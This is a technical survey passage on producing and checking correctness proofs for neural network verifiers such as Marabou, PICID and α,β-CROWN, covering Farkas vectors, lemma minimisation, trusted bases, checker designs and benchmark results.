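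3. Two more lemmas lower the bound to ¼ and then to 0.
4. With h₁ ≤ 0, the "inactive" column of the table refutes the whole query.

This proof has one node, four lemmas and five vectors, compared with three nodes and two vectors for the proof with a split. For the query z ≥ 1/1000, the thousand rounds of tightening would become a thousand lemmas, while the proof with a split would still need only two vectors. Bound tightening can save splits, but it doesn't always shorten the proof.

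### The 2022 evaluation

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou and ran it on 180 ACAS Xu queries, four properties for each of the 45 networks. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of them. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per proof.

The checker rejected the vectors at 77 leaves, about one in 19,000. A proof is complete only if every leaf passes, and the rejected leaves belonged to 16 queries, so about one UNSAT answer in seven came with an incomplete proof. Most of these queries had very few rejected leaves. One had many more, and the team suspects that it is numerically difficult, perhaps because some equations have very small coefficients.

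A vector can be rejected even when its leaf is UNSAT, because rounding can spoil the multipliers. To check the 77 leaves, the team gave each one to cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed that all of them were UNSAT, taking under 20 seconds for each. SMT solvers do badly on whole networks, but a leaf is usually much simpler than the original query. A solver that produces its own proofs could also fill the gaps in the tree, giving the user a complete proof.

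Producing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time. This figure apparently excludes any slowdown from switching off some of Marabou's bound-tightening methods, which the team did for the experiments because it hadn't yet added proof support to them. Checking the proofs usually took considerably less time than solving. The paper says it was shorter "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which probably means it took about a third of the time.

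### Why some proofs must be long

Proofs in this format can have thousands of leaves per query. The format can be improved, but there is probably no format in which every UNSAT query has a short proof.

Complexity theory suggests that some UNSAT queries have no short proof. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a computer can check quickly, where "short" means that the length grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such evidence. Verification is NP-complete, so any problem in NP can be translated into a verification query. For example, an unsatisfiable 3SAT formula becomes an UNSAT query. If every UNSAT query had a short proof, those proofs would be short evidence for the "no" answers of every problem in NP, and NP would equal coNP. Whether the two classes are equal is a major open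 problem, but most complexity theorists expect that they are not.

We can also ask whether a property holds, in which case UNSAT means "yes". *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several problems of this kind, including robustness, are coNP-complete for ReLU networks.

The limit applies to every kind of proof that a computer can check quickly, including proofs that aren't trees. But it concerns the worst case, and a particular query may still have a short proof, as the running example does. The length of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on how many splits the search makes. Elboher and colleagues point out that this number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so recording the whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network.

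### Removing unused lemmas

Marabou stores lemmas as it derives them, before it is clear whether any refutation will use them. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to remove the unnecessary ones. They measure a proof's size by its number of vectors, since all the vectors for a query have the same length. Every leaf needs its vector, so only removing lemmas can make the proof smaller.

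When Marabou proves the running example without a split, it might also store two lemmas that the proof doesn't need. Neuron 3 is always active, which gives a₃ ≤ 0, and once x ≤ 0, neuron 2 must be active too, which gives a₂ ≤ 0. The final refutation uses h₁ − a₂ − a₃ − z = 0. Because a₂ and a₃ have negative coefficients in this equation, the refutation uses their lower bounds, not these upper bounds. The vectors for the other four lemmas don't use the two upper bounds either.

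Backward dependency analysis finds such lemmas automatically, with the kind of tracing that PICID uses to get its conflict clauses. Each time the verifier refutes a leaf, the analysis marks every lemma that the refutation relies on, directly or through other lemmas. After the search has explored everything below a node, Marabou can delete the unmarked lemmas stored there, which frees memory during the run as well as shortening the finished proof.

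### Removing lemmas that a refutation can do without

A refutation may use a lemma it does not need, because the left side of the combined equation only has to be negative and is often far below zero. Suppose the running example had the query z ≥ 3/2. The equation h₁ − h₂ − a₃ − z − b₁ = 0 would give b₁ ≤ −½, and a lemma would give h₁ ≤ 0. The left side of the refutation h₁ − a₂ − a₃ − z = 0 would then be at most −3/2. Without the lemma, h₁ could be as large as 1, but the left side would still be at most −½, so the refutation would not need the lemma.

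Isac and colleagues call the amount that a lemma takes off the left side its contribution. If variable j has a positive coefficient cⱼ, the contribution of a lemma about its upper bound is

cⱼ · (uⱼ − original uⱼ),

and there is a matching formula for lower bounds. In the example, this is 1 · (0 − 1) = −1, so removing the lemma raises the left side by 1. With the original query, z ≥ ¼, the left side is at most −¼ and can't afford such an increase, so the lemma has to stay.

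They propose two procedures for choosing which lemmas to drop:

- **By contribution.** Sort the lemmas that a vector uses by the size of their contributions, smallest first, and remove them for as long as the left side stays negative. This leaves the vector with the fewest lemmas possible.
- **By dependencies.** Try first to remove the lemmas that themselves depend on the most other lemmas, because dropping one of these may make many others unnecessary. Repeat until nothing more can go. A vector may end up with more lemmas than under the other procedure, but the proof as a whole might be smaller.

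Both procedures also work on the vectors that prove lemmas. For these vectors, the spare room is the difference between the bound the vector proves and the bound the lemma needs.

Minimizing the number of lemmas each vector uses doesn't always minimize the number in the whole proof, because several vectors can share a lemma. Suppose a vector has room for an increase of 1 and uses two lemmas with contributions of 0.5 and 0.6, so it can drop only one. If another part of the proof needs the 0.5 lemma, dropping it here doesn't remove it from the proof and leaves too little room to drop the 0.6 lemma. Both procedures therefore don't try to drop lemmas that the proof already needs elsewhere.

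### How much shorter the proofs become

The team tested the methods on six benchmarks. ACAS Xu, cersyve (safety certificates for control systems) and the robotics benchmark concern control. safeNLP concerns sentence classification, and the CORA queries concern a digit classifier with seven layers of 250 neurons. MaxLeaky concerns wine classification and includes activation functions other than ReLU. The table shows average changes from the original proof-producing Marabou, for queries that all versions solved. The last three columns are for the procedure that sorts by dependencies.

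| Benchmark | Vectors per proof before | Size, dependency analysis alone | Size, with minimisation | Checking time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | −80.4% | −82.4% | −87.7% | +8.4% |
| cersyve | 163,592 | −62.9% | −68.5% | −79.9% | +20.2% |
| CORA | 49,202 | −69.1% | −76.5% | −77.6% | +10.0% |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | −23.7% | −37.0% | −29.2% | −1.4% |
| Robotics | 25,550 | −53.1% | −68.6% | −65.6% | +7.3% |
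| safeNLP | 55,067 | −68.9% | −81.7% | −83.5% | +8.1% |

The paper summarises these results as proofs that are 37% to 82% smaller and take 30% to 88% less time to check, while verification takes 7% to 20% longer. On MaxLeaky, however, verification became slightly faster. Some of the faster checking on ACAS Xu came from new data structures rather than smaller proofs. These alone cut checking time by 30% before the verifier removed any lemmas.

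Dependency analysis accounts for most of the reduction in proof size. The two minimisation procedures gave almost the same results on every benchmark except CORA, where sorting by contribution made the proofs 82% smaller but increased verification time by 24%.

On CORA, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them, with averages of 1,633 seconds for checking and 1,278 for verification, so the 2022 finding that checking takes less time than solving doesn't always hold. Verification and checking together took 2,911 seconds for the original version and 1,719 for dependency analysis alone. The minimisation procedures took slightly longer than dependency analysis alone, at 1,771 seconds when sorting by dependencies and 1,849 when sorting by contribution. A user who wants a checked answer as soon as possible would therefore do best with dependency analysis alone. The smaller proofs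 from minimisation would be worth the extra time if several people had to check them.

The memory savings may matter more than the time savings. On ACAS Xu, with limits of 16 GB and five hours per query, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 queries and solved 82 UNSAT queries. With dependency analysis alone, it never ran out of memory and solved 107. The minimisation procedures did less well. Sorting by contribution solved 104 and ran out of memory on 11, while sorting by dependencies solved 96 and ran out of memory on 20. This is odd, because minimisation is supposed to leave fewer lemmas in memory. Its extra bookkeeping could be part of the reason.

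The gains were smaller on the other benchmarks. On safeNLP, where each query had only 2 GB of memory, sorting by contribution raised the number of solved UNSAT queries from 196 to 219, but 208 of the 1,080 queries still ran out of memory. On MaxLeaky, all three methods solved slightly fewer queries than the original version. The networks were also fairly small. The tests included every competition benchmark that the proof-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle, and the largest network, the digit classifier from CORA, has 1,750 hidden neurons.

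## Checking a proof, and what must still be trusted

A proof makes an UNSAT answer more reliable only if a separate program checks it, and that program can have bugs too. The trusted base is all the code and assumptions that must be correct for an accepted proof to guarantee the answer. If an answer is not checked, its trusted base includes the whole verifier. Checking can make the trusted base much smaller, but how much smaller depends on what the proof records and how much the checker must derive.

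The table compares four designs. Marabou comes with its own checker, written in C++. A second checker for Marabou's proofs runs in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. PICID uses Carcara, an existing checker for proofs from SMT solvers. Activation pattern tree proofs store only the phases that define each leaf, and their checker calls the solver Gurobi.

| Design | What the proof contains | What the checker computes | Arithmetic | What remains to be trusted |
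|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's C++ checker | Splits, lemmas, and a Farkas vector for each leaf and lemma | A weighted sum for each vector | Floating-point | The checker, its list of lemma rules, and Marabou's preprocessing |
| Imandra checker | Splits, and a Farkas vector for each leaf | A weighted sum for each vector | Exact | Imandra, the code that reads the query, and Marabou's preprocessing |
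| PICID with Carcara | Every step from the query to a contradiction | One application of a standard rule per step | Exact | Carcara, and PICID's preprocessing |
| Activation pattern tree proofs | The phases that define each leaf | A mixed-integer program for each leaf | Floating-point | The checker, the bounds it computes, and Gurobi |

### Marabou's own checker

The checker that Isac and colleagues wrote in 2022 first confirms that the query matches the constraints at the root of the proof tree. It then walks through the tree depth-first and keeps a list of the bounds that apply at the current node:

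- At a split, it confirms that the children are the phases of a ReLU that appears in the query, and updates the bounds for each child.
- At a lemma, it confirms that the new bound follows from an older one by a permitted rule.
- At a leaf, it combines the equations using the Farkas vector and confirms that the result can only be negative.

Checking the proof requires no simplex, splitting rule, search or division. Avoiding division makes the arithmetic more stable. The team proposes treating the checker as trusted code, as is common for proof checkers.

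The C++ checker still uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could repeat an error that the verifier made. Consider again the running example with its constant 1 replaced by ten copies of 0.1. The query z ≥ 0 is then SAT, because z is always 0. With neuron 1 active, the Farkas vector from the original proof gives

a₁ − h₂ − a₃ − z + (0.1 + 0.1 + ... + 0.1 − 1) = 0.

The bracket is exactly 0, so the left side can reach 0 and the vector proves nothing. But if a checker adds the terms one by one in 64-bit arithmetic, it gets about −10⁻¹⁶ for the bracket. A checker that accepts any negative number would accept this vector and the one for the other leaf, and so certify a false answer. It could guard against this by requiring the result to be below a small negative threshold, but it would then reject some good proofs.

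If a leaf fails the check, the user gets a warning, and the checker can pass the leaf to cvc5, as it did with the 77 rejected leaves in the 2022 experiments. For those leaves, the user must also trust cvc5, unless cvc5 supplies its own proof.

### A checker that is proved correct

Proving the verifier itself correct could remove the need for a checker, but Desmartin and colleagues consider this close to infeasible for a mature verifier such as Marabou, a complex library that runs on several platforms. Researchers have written small verifiers with correctness proofs, but these have not scaled. In their paper on PICID, Isac and colleagues mention Rocq-NN-Roll, a verifier that was built and proved correct in the proof assistant Rocq and handles networks of only a few neurons.

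A checker is a much smaller program than a verifier. Desmartin and colleagues wrote theirs in Imandra, which runs programs in a subset of the language OCaml and can also prove theorems about them, so theorems about the checker apply directly to the code that runs. Imandra also computes with exact real numbers. In the example with ten copies of 0.1, it would compute the bracket as 0 and reject the vector.

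At a leaf, the checker rewrites each upper bound x ≤ u as u − x ≥ 0 and each lower bound x ≥ l as x − l ≥ 0. It then adds these expressions, with suitable non-negative weights, to the combined equation. For the leaf of the running example in which neuron 1 is active, this gives

(a₁ − h₂ − a₃ − z) + (0 − a₁) + (h₂ − 0) + (a₃ − 0) + (z − ¼) = −¼.

Every variable cancels, leaving −¼. If the leaf had a solution, the first bracket would be 0 and the others would be at least 0, so the sum could not be negative. The checker accepts a leaf if the sum is a negative constant.

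The team's main theorem is that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the query has no solution. They prove it by induction on the tree. For leaves, they use a version of the Farkas lemma, which they also proved in Imandra, though only in the direction a checker needs, which is that if suitable weights exist, there is no solution. For splits, they show that any solution of the parent is also a solution of one of the children. This covers splits on ReLU phases and splits that cut a single variable's range in two, so the theorem also allows input splitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the checker accepts every good proof, but rejecting one would only leave the user without a certificate.

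The theorem does not cover bound-tightening lemmas, so it applies to only one of the running example's two proofs, the one with a split. Desmartin and colleagues implemented the lemmas in Imandra but had not yet proved their rules sound, and they switched the lemmas off in Marabou for their experiments. Excluding the lemmas is a serious restriction in practice, because they are key to Marabou's performance on larger queries.

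The experiments used controllers for a mobile robot and a network that predicts collisions between two vehicles on curved paths. The times are averages per query.

| Benchmark | ReLU neurons | Proofs checked | Solving time | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

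Both checkers accepted every proof. The Imandra checker took nearly five times as long as Marabou had taken to solve the queries, and roughly 900 to 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker. The networks were small, and the team included only proofs under 5 MB. Exact arithmetic explains some of the slowdown. The Imandra checker also stores its vectors, which are mostly zeros, as plain lists that are easy to reason about but slow to search. The team expects better data structures to help significantly.

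The user still has to trust Imandra and the code that reads the query. If that code misread the query, the theorem would apply to the wrong problem. Misreading the proof tree would be less serious, because the checker would most likely reject the tree and could not accept a false claim about the query. The theorem also covers only a list of equations, bounds and ReLU constraints, not the network file or the property as a person wrote it. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the guarantee to higher-level specification languages.

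### PICID's proofs in Alethe

The C++ and Imandra checkers read a proof format that only Marabou writes. PICID uses Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so its users can choose among independently developed tools. Carcara, a widely used checker written in Rust, applies fine-grained rules with arbitrary-precision arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified it, but its codebase is much smaller than PICID's. Existing tools can also translate Alethe proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and they support only a subset of the rules for Rocq and Lambdapi.

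Some SMT solvers already write Alethe proofs, and one could in principle run such a solver on the whole query. But in preliminary tests by Isac and colleagues, cvc5 solved no ACAS Xu queries within two hours.

An Alethe proof begins with assumptions that state the query. PICID writes each ReLU as the condition that if b ≥ 0 then h = b, and otherwise h ≤ 0. Each later step derives a clause from earlier lines by a named rule. These clauses can contain equations and inequalities as well as phases. The proof ends when a step derives the empty clause, which is a contradiction.

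PICID has to add weights to a Farkas vector to use it in this format. Alethe's rule for linear arithmetic needs a weight for every constraint in the refutation, including the bounds, but Marabou's vector has weights only for the equations. PICID takes the missing weights from the coefficients of the combined equation. If a variable's coefficient c is positive, its upper bound gets the weight c, and if c is negative, its lower bound gets the weight −c. For the active leaf of the running example, all four bounds get the weight 1, and the sum is the same one that the Imandra checker builds. PICID does this conversion with arbitrary-precision arithmetic, unlike the rest of its theory solver.

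The proof of the running example then goes roughly as follows:

1. The condition for neuron 1, together with equation E5, gives two clauses: "b₁ < 0, or a₁ ≤ 0" and "b₁ ≥ 0, or h₁ ≤ 0".
2. The Farkas vector for the active leaf shows that the equations it uses and the bounds h₂ ≥ 0, a₃ ≥ 0, z ≥ ¼ and a₁ ≤ 0 can't all be true.
3. The query asserts all of these except a₁ ≤ 0, so a₁ ≤ 0 must be false. By the first clause, b₁ < 0.
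4. In the same way, the vector for the inactive leaf shows that h₁ ≤ 0 must be false. By the second clause, b₁ ≥ 0.
5. The two results contradict each other, which gives the empty clause.

PICID proves bound-tightening lemmas in a similar way. A Farkas vector proves the older bound, and further steps derive the new bound from the ReLU condition. Users don't have to trust a list of lemma rules, as they do with the C++ checker, because the proof justifies each use of a rule. PICID writes a lemma to the file only after its proof analysis finds that a refutation depends on it.

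In a longer search, most of the reasoning about phases happens inside the SAT solver. CaDiCaL records this reasoning in LRAT, a format in which each derived clause comes with references to the earlier clauses that imply it. PICID translates each entry directly into a resolution step, which combines two clauses by cancelling a literal that is positive in one and negative in the other. Steps 3 to 5 above are examples. Carcara does not need to check separately that the leaves cover the whole query, because if the search had missed a case, the remaining clauses would not lead to the empty clause.

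In a parallel run, each worker starts from the assumptions that define its subquery and writes its part of the proof to a shared file. If every subquery is UNSAT, one worker adds steps that combine the conclusions. Suppose one worker refutes the case where neuron 1 is active and another refutes the case where it is inactive. Their conclusions are "neuron 1 is inactive" and "neuron 1 is active", and one more resolution step gives the empty clause. If any worker finds a counterexample, PICID deletes the proof file.

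Sometimes the theory solver finds a refutation but can't justify it. Marabou tests each Farkas vector before writing it down. If the vector fails, PICID still writes the clause that the vector should have proved, but marks it with Alethe's "hole" rule to show that it has no proof. Carcara can check everything else and report the proof as "holey". The UNSAT answer then depends on the unproved clauses. A user can give each one to a solver with exact arithmetic, which may prove the clause or find that it is false.

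### What checking caught

Isac and colleagues ran PICID on four benchmarks and checked the proofs with Carcara. The table shows the results for the version without parallel workers. "No proof" means that PICID reached its answer during preprocessing, before proof production starts.

| Benchmark | UNSAT answers | Valid proof | Proof with holes | Invalid proof | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
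| ACAS Xu | 95 | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cersyve | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 246 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| MNIST digit classifiers | 209 | 201 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 558 | 500 | 2 | 2 | 54 |

The team reports that over 99% of the proofs were valid. This matches the table, where Carcara fully accepted 500 of the 504 proofs it checked from the version without parallel workers. With parallel workers, it accepted 527 and found holes in three and errors in two, while another 12 exceeded the limits on checking time or memory. Of all UNSAT answers, including those without a proof, about 90% had a valid proof without parallel workers and 88% with them.

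The one holey proof for ACAS Xu is for a query that earlier work had found to be numerically unstable. The other problems all came from cersyve, where Carcara rejected the proofs for two queries that only PICID had reported as UNSAT. A rejected proof leaves the answer unsupported, but doesn't show that it is wrong. PICID's own test presumably accepted the faulty vectors because it uses floating-point arithmetic, which is a good reason to have an outside checker with exact arithmetic.

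On another cersyve query, PICID answered UNSAT, although Marabou had found the correct answer, SAT. The holes in PICID's proof marked the cases that PICID may have refuted wrongly, which shows the user where to look for the counterexample. An UNSAT answer without a proof would have given no such warning. The holes help only if the user treats the proof as unfinished. Every step that Carcara could check was correct, so anyone who counted the proof as a pass would have accepted a false answer.

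These results are encouraging, but the errors cluster in cersyve, a benchmark with only 20 queries. Three of PICID's eight UNSAT answers there had a flawed proof, so the rate of flawed proofs for a numerically difficult network may be far higher than the overall average.

### Storing only the phases

PICID and Marabou can prove their answers because their refutations are linear combinations of the query's equations. The fastest verifiers refute most cases with bounds from backward propagation, which are harder to record in detail. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, which Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer presented at NeurIPS 2025, avoids this difficulty by not recording the refutations.

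An activation pattern tree proof declares the inputs, outputs and hidden neurons, repeats the property, and then lists the leaves. For each leaf, it gives only the phases on the path from the root. The proof of the running example lists two leaves, one for "neuron 1 is active" and one for "neuron 1 is inactive". The format leaves out the network's weights, which the checker reads from the same network file that the verifier uses.

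To produce such a proof, a verifier only has to write down the current phases each time it closes a case, whether it used simplex, β-CROWN, cuts or anything else. The format's main merit is that almost any verifier that splits on neurons can use it. The team added it to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. The format doesn't suit verifiers that split the inputs, because every split in the tree has to be on a neuron's phase.

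The checker has to redo the refutations:

1. Confirm that the tree is complete, with both phases present at every split.
2. Build a mixed-integer program from the network, the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs. This is the exact encoding that some verifiers use, with one 0-or-1 variable for each undecided neuron.
3. For each leaf, add the constraints for its phases and call Gurobi. If Gurobi finds a solution, refuse to certify the proof.
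4. If every leaf turns out to be impossible, certify the proof.

Three optimisations speed up proof checking. Stabilisation finds neurons that keep one phase for every allowed input and replaces their 0-or-1 choices with linear equations. To find them, it estimates each neuron's range, then tries to narrow it by solving optimisation problems. With pruning, the checker refutes a leaf and then tries the leaf's parent. If Gurobi can refute the parent too, the checker skips the leaf's sibling and moves further up the tree. The checker can also process several leaves in parallel.

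The version of the paper submitted for review reports that pruning alone raised the number of solved problems by 5% over the unoptimised checker, and stabilisation alone raised it by 36%. Together they raised it by 46%, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains.

### How well the phase-only checker performed

The evaluation used 16 networks, half convolutional and half fully connected, with 64 to 3,920 neurons and up to 1.7 million parameters each. The team chose 25 robustness queries for each network, all UNSAT, 400 in total. It left out ACAS Xu, which verifiers can solve without splitting on neurons, and residual networks, which the checker doesn't yet support. Verification, proof production and checking together had to finish within 1,000 seconds.

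NeuralSAT with the new checker finished 363 of the 400 problems (91%), while Marabou with its own checker finished 70 (18%). Marabou completed only one of the 200 problems on convolutional networks. These results fairly compare two ways to get a checked answer, but they are weak evidence about the checkers themselves, because NeuralSAT is a much faster verifier than Marabou on networks of this kind.

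The conference slides include a more direct test on 54 problems that Marabou had verified, using proofs in each format. Marabou's checker took 4 seconds at the median, 204 seconds on average and 785 seconds at most. The corresponding figures for the new checker were 3, 9 and 38 seconds. (The slides label the first two columns the other way round, but a mean of 4 seconds is impossible if half the times are 204 seconds or more.)

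Solving mixed-integer programs can be faster than adding up equations because Marabou's trees can have thousands of leaves, and its checker must process the vectors for all of them. Pruning lets the new checker refute a node near the top of the tree in one step and skip everything below it. Parallel checking may also account for some of the speed difference.

NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, each run in two configurations, solved 337 to 400 of the problems per configuration, and the checker certified 93.7% to 99.4% of the resulting proofs. The submitted version describes the proofs from each verifier's best configuration. "Undecided neurons" is the number of neurons in a leaf's program that could still be in either phase.

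| Verifier | Leaves per proof, mean | Leaves per proof, median | Undecided neurons, mean | Undecided neurons, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 95 | 36 | 601 | 545 |
| α,β-CROWN | 230 | 180 | 414 | 179 |

NeuralSAT's proofs have fewer leaves, but each leaf is harder to check. The team suggests that a verifier could split further than it needs to, so that the checker has more but easier leaves to process in parallel. A user could also run the fastest configuration during development and switch at the end to one whose proofs are easy to check.

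### A checker that has to search

The paper argues that its checker is sound and complete because each leaf reduces to a simple linear program that describes the network exactly. A leaf reduces this way only if it fixes the phase of every unstable neuron. In the paper's example with four hidden neurons, one leaf fixes a single neuron and covers eight activation patterns. The averages in the table show that hundreds of undecided neurons are common. Gurobi may be able to refute such a leaf from a relaxation alone, but otherwise it has to split into cases, which the proof was supposed to record.

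In the extreme case, a verifier proves a property without any split, and its proof has one leaf with no phases. Such a proof contains no information beyond the answer, so the checker has to solve the whole query from scratch. The format can have short proofs for hard queries despite the limit from complexity theory because the proofs are not guaranteed to be quick to check. An activation pattern tree is probably better seen as a plan for solving the query again with a different program.

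Solving a query twice with independent programs is still useful, because a bug in α,β-CROWN's bound computation is unlikely to appear in Gurobi too. The checker is also short, at about 800 lines of Python compared with 20,000 or more for a leading verifier. But its trusted base includes Gurobi, a large commercial program, and the checker's own bounds l and u, which the exact encoding uses for every undecided neuron. If one of these bounds is too tight, the encoding excludes some of the network's possible behavior, and the checker may certify a false answer.

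Isac and colleagues object that the checker is open to the same reliability problems as NeuralSAT because Gurobi uses floating-point arithmetic. The main danger is that Gurobi will report that a leaf has no solution when it has one, which is apparently how it caused Marabou's wrong answers on vision transformers. Gurobi's tolerance for small constraint violations is probably less dangerous, because it leads the solver to find solutions where there are none, and the checker then rejects a valid proof.

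The team replies that users could run several solvers to guard against errors in one of them, and that proof checkers normally rely on a small set of outside tools being correct. Running several solvers would help against ordinary bugs, and is easy because the format isn't tied to Gurobi. It would help less against rounding errors if all the solvers used floating-point arithmetic, because they could all give the wrong result on a leaf with a very narrow margin. It would also multiply the checking time.

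The team also tested the checker's code with CrossHair, a tool that explores the paths through a Python program. For this test they reduced the checker to about 100 lines, removed the optimisations, and replaced Gurobi's answer with a simple stand-in condition. CrossHair confirmed on 58 paths that the reduced checker certifies a proof exactly when every leaf passes, and then ran out of time. This result gives some confidence in the main loop, but none in the encoding, the stabilisation step or the solver, where errors seem more likely.

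Isac and colleagues tried NeuralSAT's proofs on ACAS Xu, the benchmark that the format's developers had left out. NeuralSAT gave 135 UNSAT answers. Its checker accepted 58 proofs and ran out of time or memory on 22, and the other 55 answers had no proof. PICID was slower and found fewer UNSAT answers (95 without parallel workers), but Carcara accepted 94 of the proofs.

### What happens before the proof begins

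Marabou and PICID turn the network and property into equations and simplify them before they start recording a proof. Neither tool proves that this step is correct. Their checkers confirm only that the simplified query is UNSAT, so the user has to trust that this query is equivalent to the original.

The example with ten copies of 0.1 shows why exact arithmetic in the checker can't make up for this. Suppose the verifier adds the ten copies while preparing the query, and rounding leaves the total slightly below 1. Then z ≥ 0 is UNSAT for the prepared query. Carcara and the Imandra checker would both be right to accept the proof, even though the original network violates the property.

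Activation pattern tree proofs have an advantage here because their checker builds its own model from the network file. An error in the verifier's preprocessing can't carry over to the checker, although the checker could introduce a similar error itself.

Users can also add steps that the proofs don't cover. PICID doesn't yet support queries that forbid several alternative outputs at once, so Isac and colleagues divided each property of the MNIST digit classifiers into nine subqueries before running the tool. A user who wants to establish one of the original properties needs nine accepted proofs and must also trust that the division was correct.

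In PICID's tests, preprocessing left far more answers unchecked than flawed proofs did. It settled 54 queries by itself, 46 of them in safeNLP, and produced no proofs for them. Some of Desmartin and colleagues' UNSAT answers also came from preprocessing and had no proof to check. Isac and colleagues plan to add proofs for this step but note that doing so has been difficult for SMT solvers as well. Until then, any improvement that lets preprocessing settle more queries will also increase the number of answers that nobody can check.

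## Proofs for verifiers that use abstraction or bound propagation

Marabou and PICID can write detailed proofs because they refute cases by adding up equations. Such proofs are harder to write for verifiers that replace the network with a smaller one, or that pass bounds backwards through the layers as α,β-CROWN does. Activation pattern tree proofs avoid this difficulty by having the checker refute each leaf again. Other researchers have looked for ways to record the abstraction and bound propagation steps, or to prove once that the verifier's rules, or its whole program, are correct.

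### What a backward bound depends on

One step of backward propagation is easy to justify. For an unstable neuron, the lower line is h ≥ αb. Since a = h − b,

h − αb = αa + (1 − α)h.

Both a and h are at least 0, so the line is valid for every α between 0 and 1. A proof therefore needs only the final value of α, not the gradient steps that led to it. Rounding α is also safe, as long as the checker computes the resulting bound itself.

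Marabou's proofs already contain these slopes in another form. In the running example, backward propagation can close the leaf where neuron 1 is active by setting α = 0 for neuron 2, and the leaf where neuron 1 is inactive by setting α = 1. The Farkas vectors for the two leaves multiply equation E6, which defines a₂, by these same values of α.

The upper line, h ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l), is harder to prove because it doesn't follow from Marabou's equations and bounds. It needs a rule of its own, and the rule depends on l and u. Before any split, for instance, the bound z ≤ ½ comes from three inequalities:

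- h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2, with weight 1
- −h₂ ≤ 0, with weight ½
- −h₂ ≤ x, with weight ½

Their weighted sum is h₁ − h₂ ≤ x + ½, so z = h₁ − h₂ − x is at most ½. The first inequality holds only because b₁ stays between −1 and 1. The query includes this range, but in a deeper network the verifier has to compute such ranges with further backward passes. Each pass has its own slopes and relies on the ranges of earlier layers, so a proof of the final bound has to include all of these passes.

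The record can become large. In a network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, a verifier that tunes separate slopes for every bound could use almost two million slopes just to compute the ranges of the hidden neurons. One record is enough for every case if the verifier keeps those ranges throughout the search, but if it tightens them after each split, as Clip-and-Verify does, it must add to the record for each case.

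A proof would also have to cover a great many cases. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces of the input set at once on a GPU, so it can prove a property with coarse bounds on tiny pieces. This uses the GPU well but would make a proof long. The tool also uses cutting planes and handles nonlinear functions other than ReLU, as Ladner and colleagues describe. A full proof would have to justify every cut and the linear bounds on every such function.

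*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a simple check for the arithmetic. It writes the linear constraints of a case as A·**v** ≤ **d**, where all the numbers are fractions that a computer can store exactly. A certificate is a list of non-negative weights λ. To prove an upper bound t on a quantity **c**·**v**, the weights must satisfy

λᵀA = **c** and λᵀ**d** ≤ t.

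To refute the case, the weights λ must satisfy λᵀA = 0 and λᵀ**d** < 0, as a Farkas vector does. The check takes time linear in the number of nonzero entries in A and the length of the fractions. It uses no numerical tolerances, so it doesn't matter how much rounding went into finding the weights. But it confirms only that the bound follows from the inequalities in A. If A contains the upper line of a neuron's triangle relaxation, a proof must also show that the neuron's bounds l and u are correct.

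### Joining two proofs for an abstract network

A verifier that works on an abstract network faces a different problem. Marabou can already prove that the abstract network has no counterexample, but this proves nothing about the original network unless the abstraction is sound. In 2025, Elboher and colleagues proposed a framework that proves the two claims separately. Let f be the original network, f̂ the abstract network, P the set of allowed inputs and Q the set of forbidden outputs. The proof has two parts:

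- The query ⟨f̂, P, Q⟩ is UNSAT.
- If ⟨f̂, P, Q⟩ is UNSAT, then ⟨f, P, Q⟩ is UNSAT.

A single rule combines the two parts to prove that ⟨f, P, Q⟩ is UNSAT. Stating this simple inference as a rule keeps the parts independent, so any proof-producing verifier can supply the first and any abstraction method with a suitable proof rule can supply the second.

The framework adds proof production to the usual refinement loop. It runs the verifier without producing a proof until the verifier returns UNSAT for an abstract network, then tries to produce both parts of the proof. If both succeed, it returns UNSAT with the proof. Otherwise, it refines the abstract network and continues the loop.

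The loop spends no time on proofs for networks that turn out to be too coarse. The search can also use any verifier, including a fast one that can't produce proofs. But a verifier has to solve the last abstract network twice.

Refining the network after a failed proof seems less well thought out. If proof production ran out of time or memory, refinement will usually make the next attempt harder because it makes the network larger. Refinement might help if the failure was numerical. The published loop also has no exit if proof production still fails on the original network.

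Elboher and colleagues work out the details for CORA and Marabou. Their example is the merge described earlier, in which CORA removes three hidden neurons and adds the interval [−0.55, −0.45] to the output's bias. The full network has four inputs, five hidden neurons and one output. Three of the inputs range from 0.9 to 1.1, the fourth is fixed at 1, and the output must not be negative.

Marabou requires a bias to be a single number, so the team gives two ways to encode the interval. The first replaces the equation for the output y with a pair of inequalities, s − 0.55 ≤ y ≤ s − 0.45, where s is the weighted sum from the remaining neurons. The second adds an input variable for the interval, as described earlier.

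The proof that CORA's abstraction is sound goes through the network layer by layer. It starts with a copy of the original network in which every bias has the interval [0, 0] added, which changes nothing. For each layer with merged neurons, the checker confirms two things:

- The remaining weights and biases are the same as in the original.
- The new interval equals the ranges of the removed neurons multiplied by their outgoing weights.

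Every output the network could produce before the merge is therefore still possible afterwards. Repeating this argument for each layer shows that the original network's output always lies in the set of outputs the abstract network allows. If that set contains no forbidden output for any allowed input, the original query is UNSAT.

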